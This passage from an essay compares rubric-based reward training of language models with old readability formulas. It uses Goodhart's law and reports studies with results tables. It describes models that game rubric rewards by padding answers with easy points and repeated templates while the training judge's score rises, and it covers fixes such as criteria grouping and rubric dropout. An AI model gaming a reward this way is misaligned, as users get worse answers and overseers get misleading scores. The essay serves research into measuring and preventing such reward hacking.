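|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
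| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, vital criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

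Halving the length limit made the answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. A shorter answer can still consist mostly of easy points, because the limit doesn't change what earns the reward. This test alone doesn't rule out length as the problem, since the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The row for partial credit is better evidence, because those answers were almost as long as the ones from the ordinary weighted sum but scored ten points higher.

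Giving the vital criteria three times the weight didn't help either, but grouping the criteria did. The researchers sorted each list into two to five groups without changing the wording, and an answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost.

Grouping criteria changes how much meeting an easy one adds to the score. Suppose a group of five criteria earns five points only when all five are met, and the model meets each of the other four 30 percent of the time, independently. It then meets all four less than 1 percent of the time, so learning to meet the fifth adds only 0.04 points on average. If the model meets each of the other four 90 percent of the time, learning to meet the fifth adds 3.3 points. Under an ordinary sum, it adds one point in both cases. Grouping therefore rewards the model more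 for finishing groups it has nearly completed than for collecting easy points from all of them.

The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. This did only slightly better than keeping the original wording. Giving partial credit for each group did about as well, and so did giving the whole list a single overall score. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on strictly requiring every criterion to be met. In all of these alternatives, no criterion earns points by itself.

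None of them brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The total score is still a sum of the group scores, so a strong result in one group can make up for failure in another. The answers also stayed more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little.

The researchers got the best result without using a reward, by training the model to imitate a public collection of answers, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as good as with ProRubric. Using a rubric to choose among a few finished answers may therefore be much safer than training a model to raise its rubric score. But the benefit could also come from whatever wrote the answers, since the model was copying them. Imitation also lowered the larger 8B model's accuracy on hard science questions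 by 12 points.

### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still added up the scores for each criterion, but stopped the model from relying on any one of them. At each training step, they removed a random part of the rubric before calculating the reward. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards were comparable.

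They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and checked the model every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for medical answers peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. By late in training, the answers had become templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8B model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

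| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, even the best late score with dropout was ten points below the best score without it, so stopping training in time would have helped more. Finding the right moment to stop requires paying for a stronger judge, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe a cheaper signal based on the model's own probabilities. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria led to slightly worse results than removing none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine could be due to chance.

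Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that dropout works by making tricks that exploit only a few criteria unreliable. For example, one answer might lead its group by eight points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of eight criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being removed, both leads average four points. But the first lead is always either eight or zero, while the second stays between two and six about 93 percent of the time, so training reinforces the broad lead more steadily.

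Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If a rubric contains three versions of "well organized" and each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

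The stronger judge in these tests also graded with rubrics, so the results show that dropout reduced unearned credit, but not whether it improved qualities the rubrics leave out, such as getting to the point.

### The opposite result in writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a clear success. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing with the same kind of weighted sum. Two judges then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained model, excluding ties.

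| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34 | 6 |
| Science | 99 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 76 | 55 |
| Writing | 100 | 99 |

On writing tasks, DeepSeek rated the trained model's output higher in 292 of 300 pairs and the untrained model's higher in none. GPT-5.6-luna rated the trained model's output higher in 266 pairs and the untrained model's higher in four. The model's score on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests in fields such as finance, law and literature, rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and its score on a creative writing test rose from 27.9 to 35.0. The larger 8B model also improved on both tests.

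The researchers also scored all four subjects on general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. Trained models lost 28.9 points on these criteria in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. Merely padding the texts should have lowered the writing score, so the gain is good evidence that additive rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

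The researchers say they don't know why writing improved. Just naming a relevant item earned almost no credit under the writing rubrics, but that doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the same was true in science, where the general score fell. They also considered whether the writing model worked new material into its text instead of adding it at the end, but found that placement made little difference to the reward. One possible reason is that extra material does less harm in writing. Someone who asks for a report or a story often wants it to be full and detailed, while the parent of a feverish baby needs to know right away whether to see a doctor.

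### Whether model judges can settle it

The science results are a reason for caution. On much the same answers, DeepSeek almost always preferred the trained model and GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the untrained one. When the researchers had DeepSeek check for redundancy, at most 1 percent of the science answers it had preferred passed, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers. Completeness apparently counted for enough in its preferences to outweigh the padding. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the science result would have looked as convincing as the one for writing.

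The two judges agree on writing, which is stronger evidence. But two language models may give high scores to the same features of prose even when people don't value them, and DeepSeek also scored both writing tests.

In some studies, language models' judgments of writing have agreed poorly with people's. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, using people's recorded preferences for comparison. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and about equally long, so a model couldn't choose by spotting errors or counting words. Standard reward models, which output a score without explaining it, did little better than chance. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better, but their accuracy varied widely between genres. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) also found that leading language models judged writing quality at close to chance.

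These judges were older than the two in the 2026 study, and newer ones may be better. The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be close. Telling a small model's writing before training from its writing afterwards could be much easier, so I suspect the judges are right about a large part of the improvement. But the judges can't show whether readers would notice the improvement or would also find the new texts formulaic.

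### What human readers thought

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test with human judges. They had a language model write a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests, listing about five to eight qualities and describing what earns a high or low score on each. They trained models of two sizes, first to imitate high-scoring texts and then, by reinforcement learning, to raise the total score. Four experts scored the models' responses to WritingBench requests without knowing which model wrote each one. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one.

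These gains are large, and human experts scored them, but the experts used the benchmark's own criteria and its method of combining them. They confirmed that the texts met a checklist better, which is useful because model judges often give credit for things that are missing. They did not choose freely which text they would rather read, and a reader can give a text high marks on a rubric and still find it dull.

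The gains also can't all come from the reward. Writer-R1 receives a rubric for each request before it starts writing, and the original models did not. On WritingBench's automatic grader, the smaller model improved from 0.681 to 0.816 through imitation with rubrics, and then to 0.863 through reinforcement learning. The reward therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement on that measure, and the experts' scores don't separate the two stages. Having the criteria in the prompt can raise scores a lot even without training. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in their untrained medical model's instructions, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the rubric in the instructions, training with the weaker judge never raised the score above 0.38.

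The quality of the rubric mattered too. After imitation, the smaller Writer-R1 model was no better with rubrics that a model wrote in a single step than with no rubrics. The better rubrics came from proposing 15 to 20 qualities, merging those that overlapped and describing each level of performance. There was little sign of the padding that appeared in medicine. On a separate test of long texts, the average length of the smaller model's responses grew by 23 percent, from 1,627 words to 1,998, while its quality score rose from 0.641 to 0.700.

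*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* comes closer to a free choice by skilled readers, but its reward is not a checklist. The researchers trained models on edits to score writing as a whole, assuming that an edited text is better than the original. They used the best of these models to pick the strongest of several revised versions of a paragraph. Experts agreed with its preferences 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and 72.2 percent of the time when the two scores differed by more than one point. The reward tracks something that experts value, but it is wrong about a third of the time, and a model trained hard against it would have many errors to exploit.

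A fairer test of rubric training would ask readers to choose between texts from before and after the reinforcement learning, without giving them a checklist. The result would probably depend on who the readers were. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by human writers and AI models. When the models worked only from prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality. The general readers preferred the AI's writing, with odds of almost two to one, although they hardly agreed about individual passages. A developer who used the general readers' votes to choose the criteria for a writing rubric could reward prose that trained writers consider worse.

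## Why a good predictor can be a poor target, and whether this applies to checklists

Rubrics and readability formulas can both help identify the better of two finished texts, but editing or training toward them has often left texts no better and has sometimes made them worse. This can happen when some other factor raises both the score and the quality of a text, because changing the text only to raise its score leaves that factor unchanged.

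Duffy and U'Ren, who ran the Navy's rewriting experiments, suggest that a good writer may be a conscientious one, who uses simple words and sentences but also organizes the material, gives examples and makes the transitions clear. Short sentences would then be a sign that a text is easy to read, but much of the ease would come from the organization, examples and transitions.

### A model of the careful writer

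A small model with invented numbers shows how misleading the score could be. Let K stand for the care a writer takes, E for how easy the text is to read, and S for its readability score, with higher meaning easier. Care raises both of the others:

E = K + other influences on ease

S = K + other influences on the score

Suppose all of these average zero and K has a variance of 1. The other influences on the score have a variance of 0.25 and are unrelated to everything else. The score then has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from care. The best prediction of ease multiplies the score by 1 ÷ 1.25, so a text that scores one point higher is on average 0.8 points easier. If the other influences on ease also have a variance of 0.25, the score explains 64 percent of the variance in ease, about as much as the real formulas explained in the older studies.

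A librarian can use this score to choose between texts. Choosing one that scores 3 over one that scores −3 gains 4.8 points of ease on average, because the writer of the first text probably took more care. An editor who adds periods to the second text until it also scores 3 would predict the same gain but get none of it, because the added periods don't change how much care the writer took.

In reality, the features that a formula counts surely have some effect of their own. Anderson and Davison, for all their criticism, call it foolish to suppose otherwise, since a reader has to get through any text word by word and sentence by sentence. So let each point on the score itself add *b* points of ease, and let care add *a* points in other ways:

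E = a × K + b × S + other influences on ease

Across finished texts, each point on the score now predicts 0.8*a* + *b* points of ease, but an edit that changes only the score adds just *b* points of ease for each point it adds to the score. In every row of the table, the predicted difference between texts one point apart on the score is 0.8 points of ease.

| Effect of care in other ways (*a*) | Direct effect of the score's features (*b*) | Gain predicted from a six-point edit | Gain delivered |
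|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Prediction from finished texts can't show which row of the table is true, however many texts a researcher collects, but rewriting experiments can. The Navy's recruits gained almost nothing from a six-grade improvement in readability score, so that result belongs near the top of the table, while the more successful experiments belong further down. The direct effect can even be negative, as when an editor shortens a sentence by cutting a "because" that readers needed.

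A familiar subject, like care, could raise both ease and the score. Anderson and Davison think that word difficulty predicts comprehension mainly because it indicates how much background knowledge a text requires. They cite a 1979 study in which Indians and Americans read letters about an Indian wedding and an American one. Only two words in the Indian letter, "sari" and "dhoti", would have been unfamiliar to any of the Americans, and neither was important in it. Still, a vocabulary test on those two words would have predicted very well who understood the letter, because it would have separated the Indians from the Americans. Teaching the Americans both words would have taught them very little about Indian weddings. Similarly, an editor who has to keep a text's subject can hardly change how familiar it is to readers.

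### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. People usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and readability formulas provide examples of all four.

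Choosing texts by an imperfect score also selects those that score too high by luck, which is why the librarian gains 4.8 points and not six. Pushing a score to an extreme can take it outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal, as when random periods brought news sentences down to grade 1.4. Changing the score directly can bypass whatever connected it to the goal. The editor makes this mistake, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to a teacher changing pupils' grades without teaching them anything. People with different aims can also exploit a score that someone else relies on. The standard example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill and sell. Publishers who split sentences to satisfy textbook committees responded to a similar incentive.

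Goodhart's own version is about the regularity collapsing, and the model shows when that happens. If editors raise every text's score by six points, the score predicts differences in ease as well as before. This fits the Navy results, in which the formula mostly went on predicting which passages were harder after the researchers had simplified them all. But if editors raise scores by different amounts, unrelated to the writers' care and with a variance of 1, each point on the score predicts only 0.44 points of ease, and the share of variance that the score explains falls from 64 to 36 percent. A school that buys books by score is then worse off, even if the editing harmed none of the books, because the score is a less reliable guide to which books are easy.

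Selecting finished texts can also go wrong if the selection is extreme enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing texts with higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. If very large errors are common enough, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. Such an error is unlikely to appear when a rubric is used to pick the best of six answers. It is much more likely to appear in a training run that produces hundreds of thousands of answers, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

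*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the causal argument to language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model trained on them may learn to favor length. Selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. Length plays the same role here as short sentences do in the model of the careful writer. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question in formalizing when such a proxy helps and when it harms.

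### Neglect of whatever nobody listed

Even a criterion that causes quality can be a bad target if work on it displaces something more valuable. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

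In their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the measurement is perfect, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is:

value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × unmeasured effort displaced)

Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills is worth 1, a unit on thinking skills is worth 2, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills. The best bonus is then 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If learning basic skills instead makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that each extra unit adds half a unit, the best bonus rises to 2. Measurement error lowers the best bonus if the teacher dislikes risk. The same theory could explain why homeowners seldom offer contractors a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, since it would draw effort away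 from courtesy and attention to detail.

The model assumes that teachers teach some thinking skills without a bonus, and an incentive can make them stop. Language models similarly gave fairly concise medical answers before rubric training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that during training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for criteria that required including something, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for criteria that required avoiding faults.

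Readability formulas left out at least one important quality, which is how interesting the text is. Anderson and Davison describe experiments in which more than 400 third- and fourth-graders learned sentences that other children had rated as interesting (a gorilla smashing a school bus) or dull (old shoes in a closet). Interest explained over 30 times as much of the variance in recall as readability did. The basal-reader editors who cut episodes from the story about Benjy's dog house lowered its grade level, but most of the children preferred the original.

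Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that neglect of this kind is unavoidable in AI training. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities people care about, and a model has limited resources, the model will devote too few of those resources to the qualities left out. The proof holds whether the evaluation is a checklist, a reward model or a human rating.

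Suppose that readers value two qualities equally, the checklist covers only one of them, and the model's behavior depends half on the reward and half on what readers want. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort put into it, the model puts 80 percent of its effort into the listed quality. Compared with an even split, which would be best, the unlisted quality falls by 37 percent, but the total falls by only 5 percent. If the reward alone determined the model's behavior, the unlisted quality would fall to zero and the total would fall by 29 percent.

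These losses are measured against the best possible use of the same effort, and the model may have been much further from that ideal before training. Training can also make a model more skilled, which could improve every quality. The proof also assumes that effort on one quality never helps another, which rules out the case where Holmstrom and Milgrom found incentives most useful. Wang and Huang therefore give good reason to expect that training will neglect some qualities, but not that this neglect will outweigh the gains from training.

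### Criteria that make up for one another

Even if meeting each criterion improves quality and the list is complete, training a model to maximize the sum of the verdicts can make its answers worse. Suppose a medical answer is scored from 0 to 1 on how clearly it states the main decision and from 0 to 1 on how much relevant detail it gives. Its usefulness is the product of the two scores, but the reward is their sum. Changing an answer from 0.5 on both to 0.2 for clarity and 0.9 for detail raises the reward from 1.0 to 1.1 but lowers the usefulness from 0.25 to 0.18.

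The medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed in much this way, but researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from adding up the criterion scores. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to the adding up, and has the stronger evidence for at least part of it, because regrouping the same criteria recovered some of the loss. Giving each group a failure condition, which supplies some of the missing prohibitions, accounted for only another 2.3 points out of 100. But most of the loss remained under every rubric reward the researchers tried, so omissions could still explain much of it. In all four subjects they studied, the rubrics also rewarded correct, relevant material that no criterion required, and this material made the answers more repetitive.

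That extra material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and by 18.9 in writing, so the incentives were quite similar, but training seems to have had opposite effects in the two fields. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, detail may come at the expense of the other qualities in medicine and support them in writing, but nobody has tested this.

### How far checklists resemble readability formulas

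Few researchers have compared rubrics with readability formulas directly, so the arguments for and against the comparison rest mostly on inference. One similarity is that many criteria for good writing have no better causal support than sentence length did. According to *What is Good?* (2026), established accounts of writing quality, such as rhetoric's emphasis on clarity and creative writing teachers' advice to use concrete detail, name features that accompany quality without showing that quality depends on them. A novelist may include concrete details after noticing something worth telling, but a language model can meet the same criterion by inventing the color of a coat.

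Rubrics also resemble the formulas in emphasizing what is easy to check, since most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied goes to things an answer should contain. Researchers then tend to report success on the proxy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that the usual published result is rubric coverage, which is what training raises. A schoolbook publisher who edited a book to reach a second-grade reading level and then advertised that level was doing much the same. Manheim and Garrabrant say that using several measures at once leads to similar problems, so a longer list does not necessarily help.

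The most important difference from readability formulas is that a rubric can include part of what the reader needs. If a patient needs emergency care, changing an answer to say so improves it, whatever else it contains. In the model of the careful writer, meeting such a criterion has a large direct effect, while splitting a sentence has a small one. Many criteria, such as mentioning whiplash after a car accident, fall somewhere between. A developer could find out where a criterion falls by changing answers just enough to meet it and testing both versions on readers, as the Navy did with words and sentences.

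Developers can also write a separate rubric for each prompt, whereas a formula applies the same weights to a picture book and an insurance policy. Training compares several answers to the same question, so a feature can't correlate with quality merely because it tends to occur in texts on easy subjects. Anderson and Davison suspected that short words predicted readability for that reason. A rubric can still reward features that usually accompany a good answer, such as length.

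A judge that understands text is harder to fool than a formula that counts periods. In a related argument about measuring difficulty, *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) interprets the old formulas as rough estimates of surprisal, which measures how unexpected the words are. Language models can estimate surprisal directly, and according to the paper they outperform the formulas because "they drop the proxy". But surprisal is still a proxy for comprehension. A writer could lower it by using clichés, just as a model can satisfy a judge with a vague sentence about the right topic.

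Duffy and U'Ren saw a detailed checklist as a possible replacement for the formulas. They thought that formulas had narrowed attention to words and sentences, and pointed to a 1978 Defense Department standard that turned research on comprehension into explicit rules about graphics, procedures and highlighting. They expected the standard to improve manuals but to cost too much by itself, because writers would need training and someone would have to check every detail of every draft. They suggested building the rules into computer editing systems, and a language model judge now does this kind of checking cheaply. They also proposed giving one expert or team the sole job of making a manual usable, with the authority to apply such rules where they fit. Rubric training usually automates the checking but leaves out this discretion over when to apply a rule.

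Developers can also revise a rubric after seeing what a model does with it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers some theoretical support for this. In its model, a program with limited resources is given a list of only some of the things a person values, and improves those. If it reaches a stable result, everything the person values that is not on the list ends at its lowest possible value. In the paper's main example, the person gains at first and loses later, much as the stronger judge's scores for the medical answers rose and then fell. If the person regularly changes the list to account for what the program has neglected, the gain can last. This depends on the person noticing the neglect, which is hard if every check uses the same rubric.

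According to Anderson and Davison, researchers made no fundamental change to readability formulas after 1928. One reason may be that the formulas shaped the texts used to test them. Publishers gave younger children ever simpler language, so new studies of schoolbooks found an even stronger link between simple language and young readers. Anderson and Davison call this "generations of inbreeding". The same could happen to rubrics. If a developer collects examples of good writing from models trained on an old rubric, the developer will find that good writing meets that rubric.
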